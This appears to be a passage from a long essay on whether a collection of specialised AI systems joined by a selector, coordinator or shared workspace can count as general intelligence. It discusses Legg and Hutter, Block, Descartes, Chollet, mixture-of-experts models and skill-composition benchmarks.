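Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in the set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

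- π is the agent. It is any rule that takes the history so far (observations, rewards and past actions) and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule that gives the next observation and reward. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
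- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand and one of 20 bits about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

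The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Under this definition, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because chess is a complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that records which actions have led to rewards, because that program does slightly better than chance in a great many environments.

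Legg and Hutter's definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". A selector with a thousand specialists takes in a history and outputs an action, so together they count as one agent, π. Legg and Hutter do criticise a machine that is only a set of algorithms for answering IQ questions, because it would be "next to useless" at anything else. Such narrow coverage would be just as serious a flaw in a single network.

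The formula also allows a finite collection of specialised systems to score well in principle. The weights add up to no more than 1, so a long enough list of environments can account for nearly all of the total. But the list would have to start with the simplest environments, which are mostly not the tasks people care about, so a collection for chess, translation and holiday planning would score close to zero.

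This result depends on the weights, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If the weights reflected economic value instead, the same three specialists would score much better. Legg and Hutter also concede that the ranking of agents can change with the programming language used to measure complexity. No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

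### What it costs to identify the task

The agent in Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't know which environment it is in. A collection therefore can't score as well as the right specialist would in each environment unless its selector can find out which specialist that is, and it may lose some reward while finding out.

Sometimes the selector gets the information it needs whichever specialist it uses. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds, so the best guess is two. A collection could have one specialist for each case. The player sees the coins after every round, whatever the guess, so the selector can learn which specialist to use during the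 game.

In other environments, the agent has to try inferior actions to learn. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps, they have 900 and 936. The explorer only catches up at step 640, so exploring is a mistake in any shorter task.

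A selector can't always discover the difference between two tasks in time to choose the right specialist. In another example, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player says "yes". In the thirteenth round, a player who says "yes" is shot. Until then, the game is identical to a harmless version, so a selector with a specialist for each version would have no evidence for choosing between them.

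A selector can reduce these risks by not committing too early. Legg and Hutter describe a theoretical agent, AIXI, that has the highest possible score under their definition of intelligence. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result across all of them. No computer could run AIXI, but practical selectors can imitate it by considering several possibilities at once.

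Practical selectors also need time to measure each problem before choosing a solver. SATzilla took an average of about three seconds to measure each random formula and 14 seconds to measure each industrial one. For some industrial formulas, the measurements would have taken up to 1,200 seconds, the entire time limit, so Xu and colleagues stopped them after 60 seconds. This happened with 19 per cent of industrial formulas, and SATzilla then used a default solver without any prediction.

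### Block's table of answers

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by what it does. The philosopher Ned Block had already attacked this kind of view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies all make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

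Block's machine is an extreme case of a collection with a selector. Each entry in the collection handles exactly one conversation, and the selector only has to match text. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may therefore play brilliantly without showing any skill at chess.

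Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about selectors in general. He imagines one system that detects which environment it is in and looks up a stored optimal solution, and another that has no stored solutions but generates and tests its own. The first performs better, but he considers only the second intelligent. In his view, intelligence is what a system needs when its stored knowledge doesn't fit the situation.

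One reply to Block is that his machine could never exist. Block himself considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), stresses that the resources the table needs rise exponentially with the length of the conversation. On Block's figures, each extra sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber worked out how much information the laws of physics would allow such a machine to store and retrieve. According to his *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), it could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most.

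Block answers that his argument concerns what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a fair defence of his claim about the concept, but it also means we can learn little from his example about machines that anyone could build. If a real machine talks sensibly for an hour, we can be sure it isn't using a table like Block's.

Another reply is that intelligence requires compression. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a proposal by Dowe and Hájek that a program must be of reasonable size as well as behave well. A small program can handle a huge number of conversations only if it has found patterns that many of them share. Block answered a similar proposal by saying that anyone who accepts it concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside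 the machine.

McDermott doubts that the table is obviously unintelligent. Suppose that scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind. Programmers have automatic methods for making software faster by working out results in advance, and in principle these could turn the whole program into a table without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that if we thought the original program was intelligent, we should say the same of the faster version. Legg and Hutter would call a giant table intelligent if it could succeed in a huge range of environments, however inefficient it was.

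The compression reply is the most useful one for judging real collections, whether or not it refutes Block. Storing some answers is ordinary. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of multiplication tables, which children memorise to avoid calculating. Block's machine, however, stores every answer, so each entry works for only one conversation. A translation program can handle countless sentences its developers never saw, and AlphaZero's networks choose moves in positions nobody prepared in advance. Block accepts that a machine's intelligence is its own if the machine has mechanisms for learning and solving problems. His objection therefore doesn't apply to a collection of trained specialists, but it becomes stronger as each specialist gets narrower and the list gets longer.

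### Selectors between language models

AI companies now use selectors to choose between language models. OpenAI introduced one, the GPT-5 router, in August 2025. According to the company's system card, it kept training the router on evidence such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. The models behind the router did not change on launch day, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said soon afterwards that GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent because the router had broken down for part of the day.

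The fast model and the slower reasoning model were both generalists, so the router mainly had to estimate how difficult a request was. This can be harder than recognising its subject. For example, the questions "Are there positive whole numbers for which a² + b² = c²?" and "Are there positive whole numbers for which a³ + b³ = c³?" look almost the same. A schoolchild can answer the first with 3, 4 and 5, but the answer to the second is no, and proving it takes advanced mathematics. A router with no mathematical ability would have little basis for treating them differently.

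OpenAI now gives paying customers a slider, but they still have to judge how hard each question is, so the selection problem remains. The classifiers in Claude Fable 5.2 only have to detect dangerous requests, which is a narrower task than deciding which model would answer best. When Fable itself delegates work, the most capable model in the group makes the selection.

A system can sometimes avoid judging a task's difficulty in advance by making a quick first attempt, as SATzilla does. A cheap model tries the task, and the system checks the result and calls a stronger model only if the check fails. This works well for computer code that comes with tests, but less well for legal advice, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as writing it.

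### Experts inside one network

Many language models also have selectors inside them. A language model processes each token through a series of layers. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several blocks of weights, which engineers call experts, sit side by side. A small router gives each expert a score for the current token, and only the experts with the highest scores process it. If the router chooses two, the output is

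y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the outputs of the two experts, and g₁ and g₂ are the shares that the router gives them. The next layer has its own router and its own experts.

The main purpose of this design is to save computation. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) describes a model with eight experts per layer. The model has about 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion for each token.

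Training doesn't assign the experts subjects such as biology or law, despite their name. The router and the experts learn together, and each expert comes to do whatever work reduces the model's errors. Developers often add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise the router may send nearly everything to a few experts. The penalty discourages specialisation by subject when some subjects are much more common than others.

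Studies disagree about how much the experts specialise by subject. Jiang and colleagues looked at which experts Mixtral used for different kinds of text and found no obvious pattern by topic. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to much the same experts. The clearest patterns were in form, such as the indentation in computer code. Zoph and colleagues had similarly found in *ST-MoE* (2022) that some experts concentrated on punctuation, verbs or proper names. When they trained a model on several languages, its experts did not specialise by language.

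Muennighoff and colleagues found more specialisation by subject in *OLMoE* (2024) than in Mixtral. Their model has 64 smaller experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. It sent computer code and scientific papers to certain experts far more often than it would have by chance. The two models differ in several ways besides the number of experts, so the comparison doesn't show why OLMoE's experts specialise more.

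Even an expert that mostly handles computer code can't write code by itself, so it isn't a specialist in the way a chess program is. It only transforms numbers that earlier layers produce and later layers use. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore one trained network that selects among its own experts. Its success shows that selection and close integration can work together, but not that separately trained specialists would work equally well.

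### When the selector has to understand the task

Choosing a specialist for each task is enough when the full list of tasks is known, each task needs only one specialist, and the tasks are easy to tell apart. A phone that identifies birdsong, scans receipts and plays chess can easily select the right program by whether the input is a recording, a photograph or a chess position. Selecting a solver, as SATzilla does, is harder, but SATzilla can learn from many past results and detect when a solver has failed.

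Ordinary requests can be ambiguous. Suppose someone types, "How do I save a group that's surrounded?" The question might be about Go, a military exercise or hikers caught by the tide. If the previous message mentioned a corner of the board, the Go program is the right choice, but the selector needs some knowledge of Go to make the connection. It also has to detect when the person changes the subject.

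To choose the right specialist for any request, a selector would need a broad understanding of language, many subjects and what people usually want. It might still play Go badly and know little about tides, just as a good family doctor can refer patients to a surgeon without being able to operate. Much of the collection's generality would then be in the selector, even though the specialists would provide most of the skill.

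## Tasks that need several skills at once

A selector hands each task to one specialist, which doesn't help when no single specialist can do the whole task. For example, a traveller who needs to read a hotel's letter in Spanish and change an itinerary to fit it needs both translation and planning. Other tasks combine other skills, and a collection with a separate specialist for every combination would be impossibly large.

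### Descartes's argument from the number of occasions

René Descartes used an argument of this kind in 1637 to explain how we could tell a machine from a person. In part 5 of the *Discourse on the Method* (English translation on IntraText), he imagines machines that look like us and imitate our actions. He thinks they would fail two tests. First, a machine might cry out when someone touches it in a certain place, but it couldn't arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, because it acts only from the arrangement of its parts, while reason is a "universal instrument" that we can use on any occasion.

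The argument about breadth has four steps:

1. A machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action.
2. Life calls for an enormous variety of actions.
3. No machine could contain so many arrangements.
4. Therefore, no machine could act in all the situations in which reason enables us to act.

Descartes calls it "morally impossible" for a machine to have so many arrangements, an old expression meaning impossible in practice, even if it involves no contradiction. Block's table of stored conversations therefore doesn't refute him, since it needs one entry for each occasion and nobody could build it. Descartes also anticipated the argument from Go. A clock measures time more accurately than we can, he notes, and he concludes that animals' superior skill at certain things doesn't show that they have minds.

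Simple counting supports the third step. The number of ways to choose k skills from a list of N is

N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. With 100 skills, there are 161,700 sets of three and 75,287,520 sets of five. A company that trained one specialist a minute, day and night, would need 143 years to cover the sets of five. If the order of the skills matters too, each set of five has 120 possible orders, and the total rises to about nine billion. Most of these combinations would never be useful, but nobody could list in advance all the ones that would.

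### Reusable parts

The first step is weak because a machine doesn't need a separate part for every action if it can combine the same parts in different ways. Descartes himself mentions that automata can make many different movements with few parts. A pocket calculator has no separate mechanism for each sum, and 26 letters are enough to write every English book.

The toolbox from the debate about AlphaGo Zero is general because its tools cover the steps that most jobs have in common. Similarly, a system of 101 components, made up of 100 reusable specialists and a coordinator, might handle any of the 75 million sets of five skills that can be drawn from 100.

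Descartes could reply that tools can't build a wardrobe by themselves. Someone has to decide which tools to use, in what order and on which piece of wood, and on his view that person has the universal instrument. This is a good objection to the claim that the tools alone are general. But it doesn't support his conclusion about machines, because the coordinator may also be a machine and, like a selector, it doesn't need the specialists' skills.

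Coordinating a large set of tools is difficult in practice. *SkillNet* (2026) reports tests of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with packaged skills. The agents did clearly worse when they had to find the right skills in a large library than when the researchers gave them those skills directly. The difference was greater on hard tasks.

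### Decomposable tasks

Reusable parts work best on decomposable tasks, which people can split into subtasks and do separately, with little information passing between subtasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

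This division works because each agent needs only the finished output of the one before. Agent D can calculate revenue growth from C's numbers without any record of how C found them. The agents still need some shared conventions. If C records revenue in thousands and D reads it as millions, the report will be wrong by a factor of a thousand even though D's arithmetic is correct. A later result may also require an earlier agent to do more work. If D finds that revenue doubled in one year, B may need to search again to find out whether the company bought a competitor.

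Explaining a move during a game is much harder to divide between specialised systems. Suppose a Go program chooses the moves and a language model talks to the opponent. The program sends the language model its move and an estimated 62 per cent chance of winning. The opponent asks, "Why didn't you save the stones in the corner?" The answer depends on which lines of play the program considered and why it rejected them, but the program sent none of this. The language model can invent a plausible reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with why the program chose the move.

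Sending more information helps only if the language model can use it. A record of all 1,600 simulations behind a move would contain the answer, but the model would need to know Go to find it. This may be why the combined system that predicted human Go moves did better when its language model received the specialist's internal numbers than a written list of moves. The two parts become less like separate specialists as they have to share more.

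Several people can write an encyclopedia by taking different articles, but they would struggle to write a novel by taking different chapters, because a change to a character in chapter two can affect every later chapter. Deciding what to believe may be even harder to divide, because almost anything a person knows can turn out to be relevant. This is roughly why the philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that specialised modules could explain how people form beliefs.

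### How failures add up

Dividing a task creates hand-offs, and each one can fail. If a job has ten hand-offs and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about four jobs in ten contain at least one failure. With 20 hand-offs, only 36 per cent of jobs would be free of failures. To get ten hand-offs right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

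This calculation assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one hand-off does not change the chance of a failure at another. Without that assumption, the answer could be anything from 50 per cent, if no job ever has more than one failure, to 95 per cent, if the failures all occur in the same few difficult jobs.

The calculation also assumes that nobody checks the work. If three agents do each step independently and the majority answer is used, each step succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 60 to 93 per cent. A check that catches nine failures in ten, never rejects good work and allows one retry gives the same improvement.

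*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies voting to a far longer task, a puzzle with 20 disks that takes over a million steps. An agent that made one mistake in every 10,000 steps would have almost no chance of finishing it correctly. The paper's system generated at least three answers for each step, kept generating more until one had a large enough lead in votes, and completed the puzzle without an error. Voting suits this puzzle because each step is small and has a definite answer, but it would do little for agents C and D if every copy of D misread thousands as millions.

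A further assumption, that each part works as well within a long job as it does alone, can be badly wrong, as Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) found in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained a language model, RLM-27B, to work in a harness that keeps long documents outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts up the documents and sends the pieces to fresh copies of a language model. They picked 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5 per cent of the time. They then joined random sets of four, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task, and allowed two attempts at each.

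RLM-27B completed all four tasks 55.2 per cent of the time, but it should have done so at least 90 per cent of the time if the tasks had not affected each other. By default it did all four in one continuous record, which became longer and less like anything in its training. Zhang and colleagues then trained it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself, and its success rate rose to 77.5 per cent. Advising it to do this, without the training, reduced the rate from 55.2 to 47.2 per cent.

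A hand-off may lose information that the next part needs, but it also removes clutter. The benefit is largest when the whole task is new but its pieces are small and familiar. Zhang and colleagues trained systems on short examples of six kinds of task and tested them on examples 2 to 64 times as long. Their harness generally did much better on the longer examples than the model alone, because it could repeat the same small steps more often.

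### Skill-Mix

A single network doesn't have to pass work between separate programs, but it may still be unable to combine its skills. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues tested this with a list of 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they picked a topic and k skills at random, then asked a model to show all the skills in a passage of at most k − 1 sentences. The passage had to make sense and keep to the topic.

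In one test, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had to write a passage about duelling that contained a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group) and some everyday physics. It wrote a duellist's boast that victory was as certain as the fall of an object and that any defeat would be the fault of uneven ground. The passage was one sentence over the limit, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check. When the researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves, they averaged over seven minutes per question.

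The table gives the share of questions on which each model got full marks in at least one of three attempts, with GPT-4 as the grader.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

When GPT-4 failed, it usually still showed most of the skills. When a task needed six skills, its best attempts showed 84 per cent of them on average. If it had shown each skill independently at that rate, all six would have appeared together about 35 per cent of the time, not far from the 29 per cent it achieved.

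The large number of combinations makes the test useful, because a model can't have seen them all. Yu and colleagues estimated how often a given combination of skills and topic would appear in a training corpus of 50 billion sentences. They first removed the 17 commonest skills. Each remaining skill appeared in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences on average, and each topic in at most 0.22 per cent. For five skills, the expected number of examples was therefore at most

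0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

so no more than about 7 per cent of combinations should have appeared at all. GPT-4 got full marks on 12 per cent, even though the researchers also deducted points for naming a skill in the text. More than a third of its successes must have been new combinations. The estimate treats the skills as independent, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

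GPT-4 graded its own work, which is a weakness of the test. However, the researchers checked samples by hand and found that human graders' scores differed more from each other than their average did from GPT-4's. The result is still evidence against the idea that a language model only stores separate capabilities, because GPT-4 could combine skills in ways it had not seen, although it became much less reliable with each added skill.

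### How newer models combine skills

Newer models can handle longer combinations of skills, but they still lose some accuracy. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 558 skills in nine areas, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task has two to ten steps. Each step after the first depends on the previous answer and needs a skill from a different area than the step before, so a model might have to solve an equation and then use the result to plan a schedule.

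| Model | Score per step, one skill at a time | Score per step, mixed skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% |

The three strongest models lost about five points, while the smallest lost up to 13. Scores fell most on planning, where GPT-5.5 dropped from 58.2 to 44.5 per cent. He et al. found that models often kept using the skill and answer format from the previous step when the next step needed different ones. The study did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the loss may now be smaller.

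The difficulty of switching between skills is different from the difficulty of the skills. The researchers measure the difficulty of switching by dividing a model's average accuracy on two skills separately by its accuracy when one skill follows the other, after adding 0.1 to both figures. If a model scores 80 and 70 per cent separately and 65 per cent on the pair, the result is 0.85 / 0.75, or about 1.13. A result of 1 would mean switching did not lower accuracy. Science questions were among the easiest in the test, but switching to or from them was among the hardest things the models had to do.

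Part of the difficulty comes from how models are trained. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of practice. One copy of a small model practised single operations, such as inserting an item into a list. Another practised sequences of operations, such as taking the list 1, 2, 3, inserting 4 before the last item, deleting the first item and inserting 5 in second place, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. Practising single operations often improved those operations but did little for sequences that mixed them. Practising sequences improved sequences and usually the single operations too.

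The gap was largest when a task split into branches and the model had to combine their results later. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the separate operations, but the version trained only on those operations soon fell to almost zero accuracy as the combined task grew longer.

He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the chance that a model fails somewhere in a sequence:

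chance of failure ≤ C × ε

ε is the error rate in single-operation practice. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a situation arises in a whole sequence to how often it arose in practice. If practice matches the sequences perfectly, C equals the number of steps, so a 1 per cent error rate guarantees at most 20 per cent failure over 20 steps. But if a situation arises in every sequence and made up only one in 500 practice examples, C is at least 500. A 1 per cent error rate then guarantees nothing, because the model could fail in that situation every time and still score 99.8 per cent in practice.

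In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each, but those gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues found that showing open-source models examples of simple skills could make the models worse at tasks that combined them.

A model doesn't have to train on every combination of skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised a small model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent, and a larger model's from 58 to 78 per cent. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). Their models reused parts of old solutions in arrangements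 that had not appeared in training, although some arrangements remained difficult.

Researchers disagree about whether a model must see examples of combined skills before it can learn to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training by trial and error extended two-part skills to problems with three to five parts, but did not help when the model had never seen a combined example. Earlier work had found that such training could teach a model to combine skills it had only learned separately.

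These results show that putting every skill into one network doesn't guarantee that the network can combine them. But practice on a modest number of combinations can transfer to others, which answers Descartes better than building a specialist for every occasion. Specialists trained separately don't get this practice, so a collection of them would probably need a coordinator that has learned to use them together.

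### A shared workspace

A collection can also coordinate its parts without putting one of them in charge. In a global workspace design, specialised modules write to and read from one small shared store. The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed this design in the 1980s as a theory of human consciousness. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* compares the workspace to a company's staff meeting. The modules mostly work on their own, but several times a second they compete to put information into the workspace. Every other module can then use or ignore the winner's information.

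The theory partly came from AI. In the 1950s, Oliver Selfridge designed an image-recognition system and pictured its modules as shrieking demons. Allen Newell preferred to picture modules as mathematicians solving a problem around a blackboard. One advantage of the design is that each module contributes when it has something useful to add, so the computer doesn't have to work out the best division of labour in advance, which can take far too long.

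Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built a version with neural networks. It repeats three steps:

1. Each module processes its own part of the input.
2. The modules compete to write to a few memory slots. The system gives each module a score s for how relevant its information is to a slot, and turns the scores into shares with the formula eˢ / (sum of eˢ over all the modules).
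3. Every module reads the slots and updates its own state.

Suppose three modules have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their shares of the slot are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. In a stricter version, only the highest-scoring modules may write. If the limit is two, the top two modules' shares become 73 and 27 per cent and the third module writes nothing.

A workspace also needs fewer connections than direct messaging between modules. If 100 modules all send messages to each other directly, they need 9,900 routes. With a workspace of eight slots, they need 800 routes for writing and 800 for reading. The number of workspace routes grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas the number of direct routes grows roughly with the square of the number of modules.

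The measured benefit of a workspace varies with its size and the task. In a test of predicting how bouncing balls would move, Goyal and colleagues found that a workspace with five slots cut the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.035. With two slots the error rose to 0.135, and with ten it was 0.080, hardly better than with no workspace. A workspace that is too small loses necessary information, while a large one may not force the modules to select what matters. When the task was to track a hidden object in a video, the workspace raised accuracy only from 70.8 to 71.3 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

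The group also trained modular networks on one Atari game and then on another, using 36 pairs of games. Networks with a workspace typically scored 13 per cent higher on the first game and 11 per cent higher on the second than those without one. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the modules keeping their knowledge better separated, so that the networks could use what they had learned from the first game to learn the second while overwriting less of it.

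These networks are small, and their modules learned together from the start, so they could develop a common code. Specialists built by different companies would have no such code, because each network represents the world in its own set of numbers. Scientific American describes a proposal by Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai for translating between, for example, a vision network and a language network. Each network places related things close together, as on a map. Because both maps describe the same world, they should have similar shapes, and a computer may be able to line them up without a dictionary. This already works for English and French, where "love" ends up next to "amour".

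A workspace is a midpoint between a collection and a single system. Its modules keep their own skills, as specialists do, but they must share a code and have access to the same information, as the parts of one network do. It would suit tasks like explaining a move in a game, because the language module could use the game module's reasons while that module was still working. Adding a module later is harder than adding a specialised system to a collection. According to *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), the new module would have to learn to translate between its own code and the workspace's, and the system would have to learn when to attend to it.

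## Tasks that nobody prepared for

A coordinator can combine existing skills in new ways, but some tasks need a skill that no part of the collection has. If a user invents a board game, some part of the system has to learn to play it. Some researchers think a system's generality depends much more on this ability to learn than on the number of skills it already has.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, contrasted two early definitions of AI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In 1968 Marvin Minsky described AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. A large enough collection of specialised systems could satisfy Minsky's definition, but to satisfy McCarthy's it would also have to handle tasks that none of its systems was built for.

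### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

Chollet sided with McCarthy and turned the idea into a formula. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how much the tasks differ from the practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

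In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks considered, of

w × S × G / (P + E)

- w is the value we place on the task.
- S is the skill the system reaches. If it never becomes good enough to count as solving the task, it scores zero for that task.
- G is the difficulty of generalisation. It is the share of the solution that comes neither from the system's starting state nor from the simplest strategy that works perfectly in practice.
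- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before it practises.
- E is experience, the amount of relevant new information the system receives during practice.

G is high when a strategy that worked during practice would fail later. Chollet imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only how to get as many sweets as possible. That strategy may have worked perfectly so far, but it prepares the child poorly for anything else.

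Suppose that w and S are both 1. If a learner starts with 10 per cent of the solution, gets another 30 per cent from practice and has a G of 0.6, it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. A specialist with 95 per cent of the solution built in can't have a G above 0.05, because only 5 per cent is missing. Without any practice, it scores at most 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05. If the whole solution is built in, the score is zero.

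A collection of any size can therefore score close to zero. The formula averages scores across tasks, so a thousand finished specialists each add a score near zero, and the collection scores zero on tasks that none of them can do. Block's table of conversations also scores zero because its programmers supplied every answer, although it could score highly under Legg and Hutter's definition.

Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more data. Chollet describes a program that stores an enormous number of situations, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, such a program could master any video game without getting any better at generalising. In the formula, the extra examples increase E and so lower the score.

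Under this formula, a doctor who already knows a rare disease and recognises it at once gets less credit than a novice who works out the diagnosis from a few clues, although most patients would rather see the first doctor. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Chollet wanted a measure that would direct research towards flexible systems, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. Giving no credit for finished skills makes sense for his purpose, but someone who wants to know what a system can do today needs to count them.

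### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, was more interested in useful work. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". According to a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do measures progress. Examples in Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

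Since the test only counts jobs, a collection with a separate program for each job would pass it. Nilsson argued that researchers should instead aim for general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn or be taught any of the thousands of jobs humans do. If an office changed its booking system, an educable receptionist could learn the new one from a colleague, whereas a special-purpose one would have to wait for its manufacturer to update it.

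MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) compares the employment test with two others. In the coffee test, a robot has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. In Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", it has to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. MIRI considers the employment test the most demanding of the three. Goertzel's test comes closer to testing educability, although a robot that already knew the whole syllabus could graduate without learning anything.

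### Whether the generality belongs to the engineers

When a new task appears, the owners of a collection can pay engineers to build another specialised system. They could repeat this until the collection covered every task anyone cared about, but the collection would not have acquired any of those skills by itself.

Chollet argues that a program written to solve one type of IQ question isn't itself intelligent. An engineer studies the question, finds a method and writes it down as code. In his words, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Unlike the program, the engineer could do the same for many other problems.

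He therefore separates two kinds of generalisation. A system shows system-centric generalisation if it handles situations it has not met before, and developer-aware generalisation if its developers have not met them either. If the developers count as part of the system, the two kinds are the same. A collection of specialised systems is clearly general together with its developers, but it stops acquiring skills if they leave.

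What matters is whether a system can keep learning without the people or processes that produced it. Humans are prepared by others too. Parents and teachers spend years on each child, but nobody concludes that the child's intelligence belongs to the teacher, and the child can go on to learn things the teacher never knew. Chollet makes a similar point about evolution, which gave people their innate abilities but did not prepare them for most of what they do now.

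A collection that built its own specialists would escape the objection. Eric Drexler proposes a version of this, in which AI services develop new services. Chollet's framework also allows for it, because he distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. On this view, AlphaZero's training method is an intelligent system with some intelligence over a limited range of games, but the chess network it produces is a skill program and has none.

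The reply seems to lend considerable support to the view that generality requires one general system, since the builder now looks like that system. To make a specialist for any task, a builder would have to work out what the task involves, find examples or a way to practise, and recognise when the result was good enough. Doing this for holidays, legal advice and newly invented games would require very broad understanding.

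Like a selector, however, the builder would not need the specialists' skills. Claude, for example, helped to produce a chess program that plays far better than Claude does. The builder could also be several programs, one to gather examples, another to write training code and a third to test the results. But the tester would have to judge work of every kind, so at least one part would probably have to be broad. Whether to call that part or the whole arrangement "the general system" is mostly a choice of words, but researchers can test whether the arrangement can learn new tasks without outside engineers.

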